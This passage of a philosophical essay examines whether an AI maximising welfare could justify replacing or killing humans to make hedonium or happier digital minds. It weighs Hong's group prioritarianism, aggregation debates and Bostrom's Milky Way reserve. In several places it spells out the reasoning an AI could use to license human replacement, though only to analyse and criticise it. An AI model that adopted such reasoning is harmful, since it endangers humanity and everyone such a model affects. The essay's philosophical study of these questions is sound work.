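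Total, average, variable-value and critical-level views all imply the Monstrous Conclusion. Stroppa avoids it with "asymptotic prioritarianism", on which extra welfare always adds value, but the value of one individual's welfare approaches a ceiling. Suppose a life with welfare w counts for w/(w + 1). A human with welfare 1 counts for 0.5 and no single mind can reach 1, so two such humans together count for more than any one mind, however happy. But the ceiling doesn't prevent many happier minds from outweighing humans. Each of Hong's supers counts for about 0.99, so ten of them count for almost twenty times as much as the human they replace.

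### When someone has to be better off

Person-affecting views give making people happy priority over creating new happy people. Strong versions hold that one outcome can be better or worse than another only if somebody is better or worse off in it. Hong shares Višak's assumption that coming into existence doesn't benefit anyone. If that is right, a strong view implies that replacing existing beings with happier ones is not an improvement, because nobody gains from it.

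On a strong view, however, the two populations can't be equally good. Suppose one of the new supers, Super Siri, were 100 times better off and everything else stayed the same. This improved population would clearly be better than the one after the swap, since Super Siri gains and nobody loses. If the original human population were exactly as good as the one after the swap, it would be worse than the improved one. But nobody in the improved population is better off than they were in the original one, so a strong view rules this out. Hong concludes that populations with different members must be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

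Incomparability protects humans only weakly, because an AI that is allowed to choose any outcome that no available alternative beats is allowed to choose a future without humans. A strong view gives more protection to people who are already alive, since someone who dies early to make room for supers is worse off. But it gives the AI no reason to prefer future generations of humans to future generations of supers.

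The philosopher Ralf Bader's version allows comparisons between populations of the same size. An AI could then replace humans one for one with supers, and the supers' greater welfare would presumably count in favour of the swap.

Weak person-affecting views treat effects on particular people as only one of several things that matter, alongside total and average welfare. Unlike strong views, they can therefore call a harmful policy worse even when it changes who is born later, as in Singer's climate example. But the swap for supers increases total and average welfare, so a weak view can judge it better overall.

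### Priority for the worse-off group

Hong's own theory, group prioritarianism, gives priority to groups with less welfare rather than to individuals with less. In one of his examples, two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think it would do more good to hire that applicant. Hong suggests this is because the job benefits the group as well as the individual.

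In another example, a nature reserve would support 100 polar bears, each with 5 units of welfare per year. A shopping mall on the same land would wipe out the bears but give 1,000 humans 1 extra unit each. The mall produces 1,000 units of welfare and the reserve produces 500, yet many people would save the bears. If the value of each group is the square root of its total welfare and the humans already have a million units, the mall adds about 0.5 to the value of the human group, while losing the bears takes away about 22.

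Someone could explain these judgements by saying that justice or biodiversity is valuable in itself. Hong prefers to explain them all by fairness between groups, so that welfare remains the only value. He quotes Thomas Aquinas's remark, which opened Hurka's paper, that even if an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone.

The theory applies a concave function, g, to the total welfare of humans and to the total welfare of supers, then adds the two results. Because g is concave, further gains to supers count for less as their total welfare grows. Eventually, adding ten more supers may be worth less than adding one more human, in which case Beneficent Replacement is false.

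### How much humanity would get

Let x be the percentage of the universe's resources that goes to humans, and suppose supers are k times as efficient at turning resources into welfare. If each percentage point gives humans one unit of welfare, humans have x units and supers have k(100 − x). With the square root as g, the best division is the one that maximises

√x + √(k(100 − x)).

At the best division, moving a tiny amount in either direction gains nothing, so 1/(2√x) must equal √k/(2√(100 − x)). Squaring both sides gives 100 − x = kx, so x = 100/(k + 1). In Hong's case, k is 1,000, because the same resources support ten supers, each with 100 times the welfare. Humans should then get about 0.1% of the resources, or about 0.01% if k is 10,000.

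With the natural logarithm, the quantity to maximise is ln x + ln(k(100 − x)), which equals ln x + ln(100 − x) + ln k. Since ln k is the same for every division, it doesn't affect which is best. Humans should therefore get half of everything, however efficient supers are.

The same method gives the share for other functions:

| Function of a group's total welfare, W | Humanity's share if k = 1,000 | Humanity's share if k = 10,000 |
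|---|---|---|
| W^(3/4) | one part in a billion | one part in a trillion |
| √W | about 0.1% | about 0.01% |
| W^(1/4) | about 9% | about 4% |
| ln W | 50% | 50% |

More efficient supers produce more welfare from each unit of resources, which is a reason to give them more, but they also already have more welfare, which is a reason to give them less. If we add up the logarithms of welfare, these effects cancel out. If we add up the square roots, the first effect is stronger, so humanity's share shrinks almost in proportion to the supers' efficiency. If supers were a billion times as efficient as humans, humanity would get about a billionth of the resources.

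The result therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of function, and Hong says he used the square root because it is simple. The 0.01% share matches a guess by Shulman and Bostrom only because he combined the square root with an efficiency of 10,000, though he finds the match striking.

Using a logarithm gives humanity a generous share of resources but greatly reduces total welfare. If k is 1,000, giving humans half of everything sacrifices almost half of the welfare that supers could have had. The logarithm also falls without limit as a group's welfare approaches zero, so an AI that used it would give up any amount of the supers' welfare to keep the humans' total from reaching zero.

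With a square root, the number of humans the universe can support also matters. If it can support only 100, humanity's ideal share is a tenth of a person. A universe with no humans and 1,000 supers has a value of √100,000, or about 316.2. With one human and 990 supers, the value is √99,000 + 1, or about 315.6. Under group prioritarianism, every swap in the original chain is therefore an improvement, including the last. If the universe can support 10,000 humans, the swaps improve things only until ten humans remain. The real universe is large enough for this not to matter, but the theory can permit most of the chain before it forbids the rest.

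### Which groups count

If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like the total view. Both favour replacement, so humanity's protection depends on treating humans and supers as different groups. Hong suggests grouping individuals by features that help to explain vast differences in welfare. Being a super is such a feature, but having a surname that begins with K presumably isn't.

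A critic might say that the people who have exactly as much welfare as Bob form a group, since their shared level explains why they differ from everyone else. Hong replies that a gain for Bob's "group" is obviously no better than the same gain for anyone else. He thinks we should identify groups partly by such judgements, because a definition that ignored them would almost certainly be wrong. He compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of statements such as "if the president had pressed the button, there would have been a war". Lewis explained them by how similar other possible worlds are to ours, but he used judgements about the statements to decide which similarities matter.

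This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, and it rules out Bob's group. But it would not persuade anyone who doubts that humanity has a claim as a group, because it relies partly on the judgement that humans shouldn't be replaced to settle which groups count. Hong openly treats that judgement as fixed. An AI that began without it might group humans and supers together as conscious beings.

The number of groups also matters, because with a logarithm every group gets an equal share. If there are ten morally distinct kinds of super, humanity's share falls from a half to an eleventh. If humans form nine groups and supers only one, humans get nine-tenths.

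Group prioritarianism does avoid a problem that *Absolutist AI* (2023) raises for a simpler solution, which is to train an AI to act as though some collection of humans is more valuable than any collection of super-beneficiaries. Since a super-beneficiary could have the same experiences as a human, the AI might conclude that human DNA is what matters. It could then replace us with many creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing. Under group prioritarianism, those creatures would add no value, because only welfare counts.

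But the theory protects humanity as a group, not its individual members. Hong's calculations add up welfare within each group, so they favour using humanity's share for whichever humans produce the most welfare. If the AI can create humans who get fifty times as much welfare from the same resources as people alive today, then on this theory it should replace us with them. Using a prioritarian sum within the group, which Hong also allows, would not prevent this.

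### Counting the welfare of the dead

Parfit objected that the average view would require research into ancient Egypt. If the Egyptians were extraordinarily happy, having a child today might lower the average welfare of everyone who has ever lived and so make the world worse. Hong accepts that his theory faces a similar objection. Suppose you have a chocolate bar to give to either Asim, who is Egyptian, or Brandon, who isn't, and the two are equally well off. If the ancient Egyptians had a golden age, Asim's group may have more total welfare, in which case Hong's theory implies that you should give the bar to Brandon.

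Hong replies that his theory never implies that giving Asim the chocolate would make the world worse, or that humanity should stop having children. This makes the result less absurd than the one Parfit described. He also considers his theory's sensitivity to history an advantage, because people may owe reparations to a group even after its members have become as well off as everyone else.

The appeal to reparations is less convincing. Reparations compensate for injustice, as Hong says, but under the theory, only low welfare matters. A group that was poor because its neighbours enslaved it has the same claim as one that was poor because its land was barren, provided their total welfare is equal. Stroppa would reject any theory whose evaluation of one set of people depends on how well unrelated people fared in the distant past. Anyone who agrees will also reject group prioritarianism, because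 it makes the value of a benefit to Asim depend on the welfare of Egyptians who died thousands of years ago.

Counting the past would also weaken humanity's claim against supers. With a square root and k = 1,000, humans should get nothing further if they have already had at least 0.1% of the welfare they could get from all the remaining resources. If whole galaxies are still available, humans have probably had far less than that. But if the AI could use only the Earth, and only for a few more centuries, past human welfare might reduce humanity's share to zero.

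### Neglecting the masses

Hong finds another case much more worrying. A handful of extremely well-off royals, the Few, live alongside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, the Masses. A rare resource can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal whose life is just okay. The Masses are so numerous that they may have more total welfare than the Few. According to Hong, the theory then favours creating the new royal if g is concave enough and the Masses are numerous enough.

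However, neither of the functions he uses to divide the universe is concave enough to produce the problem in its original form. Suppose five royals have 1,000 units each and the new one would have 10. With a logarithm, doubling the welfare of the Masses adds about 0.69, however many of them there are, while the new royal adds about 0.002. With a square root, doubling adds more the larger the Masses are, so it outweighs the new royal even more easily. The original problem requires a function that flattens out more quickly, such as one with a ceiling.

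A milder version does affect the logarithm. If the resource would raise everyone's welfare in the Masses by 0.1% instead of doubling it, this adds only about 0.001, half as much as the new royal. If the Masses consist of a trillion people with one unit each, the theory favours creating 10 units for a royal over adding a billion units for people with drab lives. With a square root, helping the Masses adds far more than creating the royal. The logarithm, which gives humanity half of the universe, therefore neglects the Masses in a case where the square root, which gives humanity a thousandth, does not.

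One of Hong's replies is to use a variable-value view within each group. The Masses' huge numbers would then add little to their group's value, so they would count as badly off and get priority. This works for the example, but Hong concedes that variable-value views have problems of their own. Using such a view would also change the shares calculated above, which rely on each group's total.

His other reply is to accept the result. Humans are the Few compared with insects and the Masses compared with supers, so a theory that always favoured the Masses might give all our resources to insects, and one that always favoured the Few might give them all to supers. Both dangers are realistic. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote Jeff Sebo's prediction that the best future population will probably consist of either many more, much smaller beings than us or many fewer, much larger ones. Hong calls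 his theory a reasonable middle ground and says that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". That may satisfy people who already want humanity to survive, but it doesn't give the drab trillion a reason to accept being neglected.

### When an AI can create new groups

If value is a concave function of each group's welfare, splitting one group into two can increase value by itself. Suppose a group has 1,000 units of welfare, which count for √1,000, or about 31.6. People then begin to oppress its bald members slightly, which makes them a separate group with 499 units and leaves the rest with 500. The value rises to √499 + √500, or about 44.7, although total welfare has fallen.

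To avoid this, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable. Oppression that creates a new group then doesn't make the world better, but it doesn't make it worse either. Under a weaker principle, effects on groups would be only one of several things that matter, so the oppression could count as bad because it lowers total welfare. But replacing humanity might also count as an improvement, since the gain in total and average welfare could outweigh the harm to the human group. Hong chooses the strong principle in the interests of humanity and accepts its "unsavory consequences".

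Suppose an AI can leave humans alone, create supers who share the universe with us, or replace us with supers. Humans already exist, so the human group is part of all three futures, even though it dies out in one. Leaving humans alone can't be compared with the other two options, because only they contain supers. But those two contain the same groups, so the theory can compare them and ranks sharing above replacement. On this theory, the AI has no reason to create supers, but if it creates them, it should keep humanity.

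This works only if sharing is possible. If the supers would inevitably destroy humanity, the AI has to choose between leaving humans alone and replacing them. Those futures are incomparable, so replacement isn't worse under Hong's theory.

An AI could also make each batch of ten supers a new group. Each swap would then be neither better nor worse, and the theory would no longer give a reason to reject the chain that ends without humans. Hong replies that we couldn't do this in practice, because we would have to treat every batch completely differently. That may be true of a human society, but an AI designing minds from scratch could give every batch a very different capacity for welfare, which is the kind of feature Hong uses to tell humans and supers apart.

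## Replies that deny welfare is interchangeable between beings

Hong's theory still lets the supers' gains make up for humanity's losses if those gains are large enough. A more basic objection to premise 2 is that welfare is not interchangeable between beings. People who raise this objection may mean any of three claims, which they often fail to distinguish.

One claim is that welfare can't be compared across beings, so there is no fact about whether a mind made of hedonium has more of it than a human. Another is that such comparisons are possible, but one being's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an online chapter on this debate, gives the example of visiting the dentist, which is unpleasant but prudent because it spares your future self something worse. If the visit cured only a stranger's toothache, you would get nothing in return for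 your discomfort, however bad the toothache was. A third claim is that each being matters in itself and not as a container of welfare, which is the complaint behind Singer's image of receptacles.

If welfare were completely incomparable between beings, premise 4 would fail, because hedonium couldn't yield more of it than humans do. But then we also couldn't say that dying is worse for one person than a headache is for another. In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell discusses a milder version. Suppose you can save only one of two people, and neither life is more valuable. Being able to save a dollar bill along with one of them shouldn't settle the choice, so perhaps the lives are only roughly equal. But rough comparisons are enough for premise 4 if hedonium yields a thousand times as much welfare as we do. The important versions of the objection therefore rely on the claims about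 compensation and about what matters in itself.

### Rawls and Nozick on separate lives

A sensible person accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later. Rawls (1999) argued in *A Theory of Justice* that the most natural route to utilitarianism is to apply this principle to a whole society. An imaginary spectator identifies with everyone's desires as if they were his own, combines them into one system and satisfies as much of it as he can. Rawls objected that this treats many people as one, and concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thought that the right principle for governing anything depends on its nature, and that a society consists of distinct people with separate aims. He held that justice gives each person an inviolability that even the welfare of everyone else cannot override.

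Nozick started from the same criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes his remark that no social entity undergoes a sacrifice for its own good. In his view there are only individual people, so using one person for the sake of others uses him and benefits them, and "nothing more".

According to the encyclopedia, Rawls and Nozick dismiss utilitarianism too quickly. A utilitarian needn't believe in a social entity or imagine that everyone is one person. She can start from the idea that it is rational to reduce harm no matter who suffers it, and treat the visit to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is involved. An AI could reason the same way. Rawls and Nozick would have to reply that benefits can make up for harms only within a single life. But this just restates their claim about compensation, so the separateness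 of persons does more to explain that claim than to prove it.

Saying that nothing outweighs a person's loss is also different from saying that nobody may impose it. If hedonium's pleasure doesn't outweigh our deaths, an AI loses its main reason to kill us, but it might have another, such as a goal its makers gave it. Only a constraint against killing rules out the act whatever the reason. Nozick held that we must accept such constraints to respect the fact that each person has only one life.

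Rawls and Nozick would divide scarce resources differently. Rawls thinks people choosing principles in a fair situation would allow inequalities only if they benefit everyone. Super-beneficiaries could then have more than humans only if humans gained as well. Nozick rejects taking anyone's property to achieve a preferred distribution. On his view, if humans freely sold their land and energy to digital minds, humans could presumably end up with very little without being treated unjustly.

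Neither argument is specifically about humans. *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, from the same encyclopedia, points out that most animals have separate existences too. Most digital minds would as well, so any protection these arguments give us from them is mutual.

### Taurek's coin

Taurek took the idea much further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same for fifty against one. Sanders applies the view to one person against ten billion, and the answer is still to flip a coin unless there is some special reason to care more about one side.

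Taurek asks us to imagine that David owns the drug and needs all of it to survive. If you told David that five deaths are worse than one, he might well ask, "Worse for whom?" His death is worse for him than theirs would be, and none of the five stands to lose more than he does. Taurek also thinks suffering doesn't add up across people, because however many people have minor headaches, none of them has a migraine.

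Taurek adds up the value of objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and he could save either five of them or the sixth, he would save the five. But he thinks a person's loss matters because of what it means to that person. The loss of a man's arm matters because he will miss it, which can't be why it matters when Michelangelo's *Pietà* loses an arm. By this standard, an AI that measures hedonium by pleasure per kilogram treats minds the way Taurek treats objects.

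If the AI leaves the hedonium unmade, no mind loses anything, so on Taurek's view there is no loss to weigh against ours. He also says the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug, and an AI that took a woman's body for its atoms seems no different. But his view gives humans no advantage once super-beneficiaries exist. An impartial AI would flip a coin if eight billion humans and one digital mind all needed the same power station to survive.

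Taurek's argument relies on the premise that if David may save himself, a bystander may save David. Taurek even accepts that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit separates Taurek's premises: the owner of the arm may keep it, and what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. It would follow that it can't be true that we ought to save the life. Parfit then asks whether there could be a difference between the owner and us. An obvious candidate is that he would lose an arm and we would lose nothing. If that difference matters, David's right to keep his drug doesn't show that a bystander may ignore the numbers, though David's question still needs an answer.

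### Claims too weak to count

If we add up every benefit, enough small benefits can outweigh one person's grave loss, and Hart notes that this is true even if each small benefit is only being spared a fleeting itch. If we never add benefits up, we have to flip a coin to decide whether to save one person or many, as Taurek proposed. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) looks for a principle that avoids both results. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

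His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, has several steps, which Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) sets out. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the relevant claims and help the side with the larger sum. Mann (2026), who defends a view of this kind, says that a claim to be spared a mild headache is so much weaker than a claim to life that no number of headache claims could win.

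Suppose that minds the AI could create have claims too. If hedonium consisted of countless tiny minds, each gaining very little, their claims would be irrelevant beside a human's claim to stay alive. But if it consisted of a few giant minds, each gaining a great deal, the principle would favor their claims over ours.

The same thing can happen with super-beneficiaries that already exist. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least 1% as strong as the strongest competing claim, ignoring any extra strength for being badly off. An AI can save either one super-beneficiary, who would otherwise lose a million units of welfare, or eight billion humans, who would each lose 50. A human's claim would need a strength of 10,000 to be relevant, so a principle designed to stop headaches from outweighing a death also excludes all eight billion human deaths, and the AI should save the super-beneficiary.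 On the total view, the AI should save the humans, because their losses add up to 400 billion units. To make the human claims relevant, the extra weight for being badly off would have to make each one 200 times as strong.

Limiting which claims count can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose a claim now counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. A rescuer can save one person's arm, a claim of 30, or a finger for each of ten people, whose claims are 10 each. She saves the fingers, by 100 to 30. In another emergency, she can save the life of someone with a claim of 100 or someone with a claim of 101, and she saves the second person. But if she has to choose between saving the arm and the first life or saving the fingers and the second life, the fingers no longer count, because each claim of 10 is less than a quarter of 100. The arm still counts,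 so she saves the arm and the first life, by 130 to 101, although she would save neither when the two choices are made separately.

*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, a reply to Horton, accepts that combining groups can reverse a result in this way but denies that this is devastating. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the approach against Tomlin's similar charge that it violates plausible consistency constraints. The reversals may be tolerable in a hospital, where someone usually has to decide about particular patients. They are more worrying in an AI that allocates planets, because its decision about humanity might depend on whether it considered the planets one at a time or all together.

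### Good for whom?

Korsgaard (2025) gives David's question a theoretical basis in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*. She argues that everything good is good for someone, so goodness is a relation, not a property. Redness is a property, so a bouquet of red flowers is red. But adding what is good for one person to what is good for another need not produce something that is good for anyone.

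In Korsgaard's example, Adam and Bella each have 6 units of pleasure. Bella loves chocolate, so giving her some of Adam's would leave him with 5 units and her with 9, raising the total from 12 to 14. Korsgaard says that this is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and that there is nothing more to say, because there is no combined person, Adam-plus-Bella, for whom it could be better. Bella is in effect a mild super-beneficiary, and the increase in the total gives us no reason to take Adam's chocolate.

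On this account, pleasure that belonged to nobody wouldn't be good, which is a problem for hedonium that consists only of a reward signal. Replacement is no more justified if the new minds are real subjects. Korsgaard imagines destroying an overcrowded, violent world and replacing it with a flourishing one that has different inhabitants. This would be better for nobody and worse for the many people who died early, and she thinks it irrelevant that the newcomers would be happier.

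Korsgaard rejects adding welfare across individuals but allows comparisons between them. She thinks you should save one person's life rather than give chocolate to thousands, because the person in danger has a greater claim on you than any one of the others. Such comparisons could still favor super-beneficiaries. If the same energy could give a human one more year or a digital mind a thousand excellent years, the digital mind may have the greater claim. But Korsgaard assumes that the same things are good for everyone being compared, so it isn't obvious how her reasoning would extend to minds so unlike ours.

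Most people think a happy world is better than a miserable one even if different people live in them. Korsgaard tries to keep this judgement by supposing that someone is about to create one of the two worlds. The creator owes it to "whoever gets created" to make their world as good as possible. In the same way, parents can have duties to their future children, and we can have duties to the planet's future inhabitants, whoever they turn out to be. This lets her explain why damaging the climate is wrong, which is hard to do on strong person-affecting views.

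However, Shiller could use the same idea to argue for artificial successors. If the next inhabitants of the Earth could be either humans or much happier artificial beings, creating the artificial beings seems better for whoever comes next. Korsgaard could point to the harm to people alive during the change, but this might be small if the change were slow and voluntary.

Korsgaard's view also has an awkward consequence for ordinary politics. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she accepts that it permits only "Pareto-optimal" changes in the name of the good, in effect changes that benefit someone and make no one worse off. A tax on a billionaire to feed a starving child would not qualify. She can still support the tax as a matter of justice, since she thinks Rawls's principles serve the common good of citizens, but she can't defend it by saying that the child gains more than the billionaire loses.

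### Cohen on keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends his bias towards keeping valuable things by describing two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. You can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to you. He also discusses the idea that we must accept some things as given, though more briefly.

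Someone could value humanity both as the particular thing it is and because of their special relation to it. The second way resembles Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to one's species. An AI could value humanity in the first way, but it would need some special relation to us to value us in the second. Cohen's bias, unlike an argument about individual losses, could apply even if nobody died early, because humanity itself is valuable and would be gone.

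The difficulty is how much weight to give the bias. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes it as non-absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how far we should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, defines the position as a reason to keep a valuable thing when destroying it might create a "(somewhat) more valuable" one. A hedonist would consider galaxies of hedonium far more valuable than we are, so Cohen's position could be correct and still permit replacing us.

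It is also unclear what justifies the bias. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog post about a workshop with Cohen, reports the suggestion that something about the existing thing must make our preference for it reasonable, perhaps that it actually exists or that it is historically connected to us. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. Humanity's history would then add to its value, but enough hedonium could still be worth more.

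Quigley instead attributes the bias to attachment. We become attached to things in our lives, and breaking those attachments is painful. As a reason to spare humanity, this has the same weakness as the appeal to grief, because someone must survive to feel the pain.

Cohen's bias favours whatever already exists. If an AI had filled a galaxy with hedonium and the hedonium was valuable, the same bias would count against turning it back into people.

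### Chappell's answer, and what regret can do

Chappell defends utilitarianism by conceding part of the complaint. He imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. Because total welfare will be the same either way, she is as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that she is making a deep moral mistake. He thinks her mistake is to want only aggregate welfare for its own sake and to treat both victims as means to it. Indifference makes sense when you choose which foot to have massaged, because you want the pleasure and don't care which foot it comes from.

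He proposes "token-pluralistic utilitarianism", under which each person's welfare is a separate final good, something worth wanting for its own sake. A better Connie would have a separate desire for each victim to live, and she would be torn between them even though her reasons to save each were equally strong. If you let one person suffer a small harm so that another gets a large benefit, you may have done the right thing, but the harm is still regrettable for the first person's sake, whereas spending $5 to earn $10 leaves you nothing to regret.

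Chappell also thinks utilitarians should say that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. He therefore agrees with much of Korsgaard's starting point but still accepts trade-offs. She thinks adding one person's good to another's breaks the relation that made each good, while he thinks each relation can give us a separate reason that we can weigh against the others. Calling goodness a relation doesn't settle which of them is right, because we often weigh different kinds of reasons.

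Seth Lazar suspects that Chappell's target is a straw man. In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) quotes Lazar's objection that aggregate well-being is just everyone's well-being taken together, so someone who values the total for its own sake already values the parts. If Lazar is right, the charge never applied to ordinary utilitarians. Connie's indifference does suggest that two people could agree on every total and still care about different things, but both would choose the same acts.

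An AI that took Chappell's advice would care separately about each of eight billion people. It would regret each death for that person's sake, but it would still kill them all, because the gain of (d − h)r would be as large as before. Chappell has a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must see people as containers. But he doesn't show that hedonium's gain would compensate anyone for being killed, and he allows that critics may still reject utilitarian verdicts about which acts are right. Regret explains why the killing would feel terrible, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to the killing itself, because it gives the AI no reason to stop.

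Two of his other suggestions might be more effective. He says utilitarians can count death as bad in itself when it cuts short someone's plans, and this harm could outweigh a slight gain from replacing them. But a strict hedonist can't accept this, since a person who dies painlessly never feels the frustration of their plans. Even if we accept it, enough happy new minds would outweigh the harm, as in McMahan's objection to Singer.

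The other suggestion concerns minds that don't exist yet. An AI that kills humans could regret each death for that person's sake, but if it doesn't make hedonium, there is no particular being for whose sake it could regret that decision. Chappell treats this as a difference in which values are at stake, not in how much value is. He leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier ones, and says that if we should, utilitarians could revise their theory of value. A revised theory might protect us, but the protection would come from the extra weight it gives existing people, since an AI could feel all the appropriate regret without giving us any extra weight.

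### The same four questions for each reply

In the table, "yes" means a reply forbids the act. The first three acts threaten humans, while the last benefits them at the expense of other minds.

| Reply | Killing humans to make hedonium | Letting humanity die out and be succeeded | Giving scarce resources to better converters | Favouring humans over existing super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
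| Principles from a fair agreement | Yes | No | Yes, unless humans also gain | Yes, if super-beneficiaries are parties to the agreement |
| Rights as side constraints | Yes | No | Only if it means taking them from their owners | Only if it violates their rights |
| Flipping a coin | Yes | No | No | No, if the AI happens to care more about humans |
| Limited aggregation | Only with a separate rule against killing | No | No, and it may require this | Yes, if their claims win |
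| Everything good is good for someone | Yes | No | Yes, if the only reason is a larger total | Yes, if it harms them |
| Keeping existing valuable things | No, but it gives a reason not to | No, but it gives a reason not to | No | No |
| Distinct goods, with regret | No, if the total rises | No | No | Yes, if the total falls |

Some entries extend a view to cases its author didn't discuss. Rawls, for example, wrote about human societies, so applying his view to digital minds requires deciding whether they belong to one. But the second column doesn't depend on such details. Most of these replies are about protecting particular beings from particular losses, and humanity could end without anyone suffering such a loss if the last humans live out full lives. Only Cohen's bias gives a reason to keep humanity going, and how strong a reason is uncertain.

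### Saving five people rather than one

A reply to the hedonium argument goes too far if it also implies that what any decent rescuer would do is wrong. Taurek and Korsgaard both deny that we have a general duty to save five strangers rather than one. Korsgaard borrows Kant's distinction between things with a price, which something equivalent can replace, and beings with dignity, which nothing can replace. She thinks that if you save three people rather than one just because they are three, you treat each of them as equal in value to the one and so put a price on them all. On her view, you may owe it to each person to save her, but you don't owe it to anyone to save as many as possible, unless perhaps you are a lifeguard.

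*Separate people have independent value*, a later essay by Chappell, makes the reverse charge, that people who refuse to aggregate fail to value individuals independently. Suppose you are about to flip a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five others when a sixth joins the five. You still flip the coin with the same odds, so the newcomer's life has had no effect on how you choose. Taurek can correctly reply that she now has an even chance of survival, like everyone else, but if you cared about her separately, you would expect to have a further reason to help her side.

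Taurek allows the number of people to matter indirectly. In his example, a coastguard captain has to choose between saving many people at the north end of a volcanic island and a few at the south end. If the islanders paid for his ship together, without knowing where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all have agreed that he should save the larger group. Suppose five people would be in the north and one in the south, and each islander was equally likely to be any of the six. Each would then have a five-in-six chance of survival under this policy, compared with a one-in-two chance if the captain flipped a coin.

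The agreement is fair only if people don't know which group they will be in. Taurek points out that a minority already living in the south has no reason to accept the policy, and that forcing them to comply would be less hypocritical than lecturing them on morality. Humans negotiating with a vast population of digital minds would also know from the start that they were the smaller group, so Taurek's explanation of why a captain should save the many gives them no reason to yield.

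Some of these replies are compatible with saving the five in the drug case. Limited aggregation favors saving them because all six people have equally strong claims. Nozick's constraints forbid killing one person to save five, but they don't forbid choosing which strangers to rescue. Someone could therefore add up benefits when deciding whom to help and still accept a constraint against killing. That constraint would forbid an AI to take people apart for their atoms, but the AI could still send every new supply of energy to super-beneficiaries, leaving humans to live on whatever they already owned.

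## Reserving a share of the universe for humanity

Someone who wants both hedonium and humans could decide in advance how much of the universe each should get. Bostrom suggests this in *Superintelligence*, right after describing an AI that converts everything, killing us all. He would let the AI convert the accessible universe except for a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for producing pleasure. In the preserve, humans and other animals could live in civilisations lasting billions of years, and could eventually become posthuman.

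Bostrom admits that if total hedonistic utilitarianism is true, reserving the Milky Way for humanity is impermissible. Anyone who prefers to reserve it, as he is inclined to, is therefore unwilling to put morality first in every case. He thinks such a person can still give morality great weight, because the outcome with the reserve is nearly as good "in fractional terms" as the outcome without it.

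### Whether a small fraction is a small loss

Haggstrom rejects this appeal to fractions because the choice affects only the Milky Way. In his illustration, the preserve contains 10²⁴ thriving beings, while the same galaxy turned into hedonium would contain 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If the theory is true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do if the decision were his. He only denies that someone who chose it would be giving morality great weight.

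On a linear view, Haggstrom is right, because each galaxy adds as much value as the one before. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect at most 20 billion galaxies, so the Milky Way holds only one 20-billionth of the attainable value, but that doesn't make its loss any smaller.

Measuring the loss as a fraction also makes its seriousness depend on how large we think the affectable universe is. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If we divide every loss by the total we could attain, that discovery made wasting a planet a billion times less serious. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example to reject a method of weighing moral theories against one another, but it is an equally good objection to Bostrom's appeal to fractions.

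A bounded view of value can support Bostrom. Suppose n galaxies of hedonium have a value of n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the AI could reach only one galaxy, converting it would add about 0.001. If the AI has already converted the other 20 billion within reach, converting the Milky Way adds about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is 400 trillion times less. Sparing our galaxy is then a trivial loss, but a strict maximiser would still convert it because even a trivial gain makes the outcome better.

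It also matters what the bound applies to. The most natural bounded view, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, limits the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations beyond our reach. Suppose aliens have already filled a million billion galaxies with hedonium. In the formula above, the last galaxy our AI converts adds only about 0.004% less value than the first. The curve is almost straight over the small stretch we can affect, so Haggstrom's objection applies again.

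To avoid this, the bound has to apply to the difference our civilisation makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. They can favour one gamble over another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness. Many of them also count good and bad things separately, each with its own limit. A single star system full of suffering could then cancel much of the value of billions of happy galaxies. An AI that held such a view would see little loss in giving up the Milky Way's hedonium but would strongly object to leaving the humans there free to hurt one another.

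### Two million galaxies for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the universe:

- **Policy A** gives all resources to humans.
- **Policy B** gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
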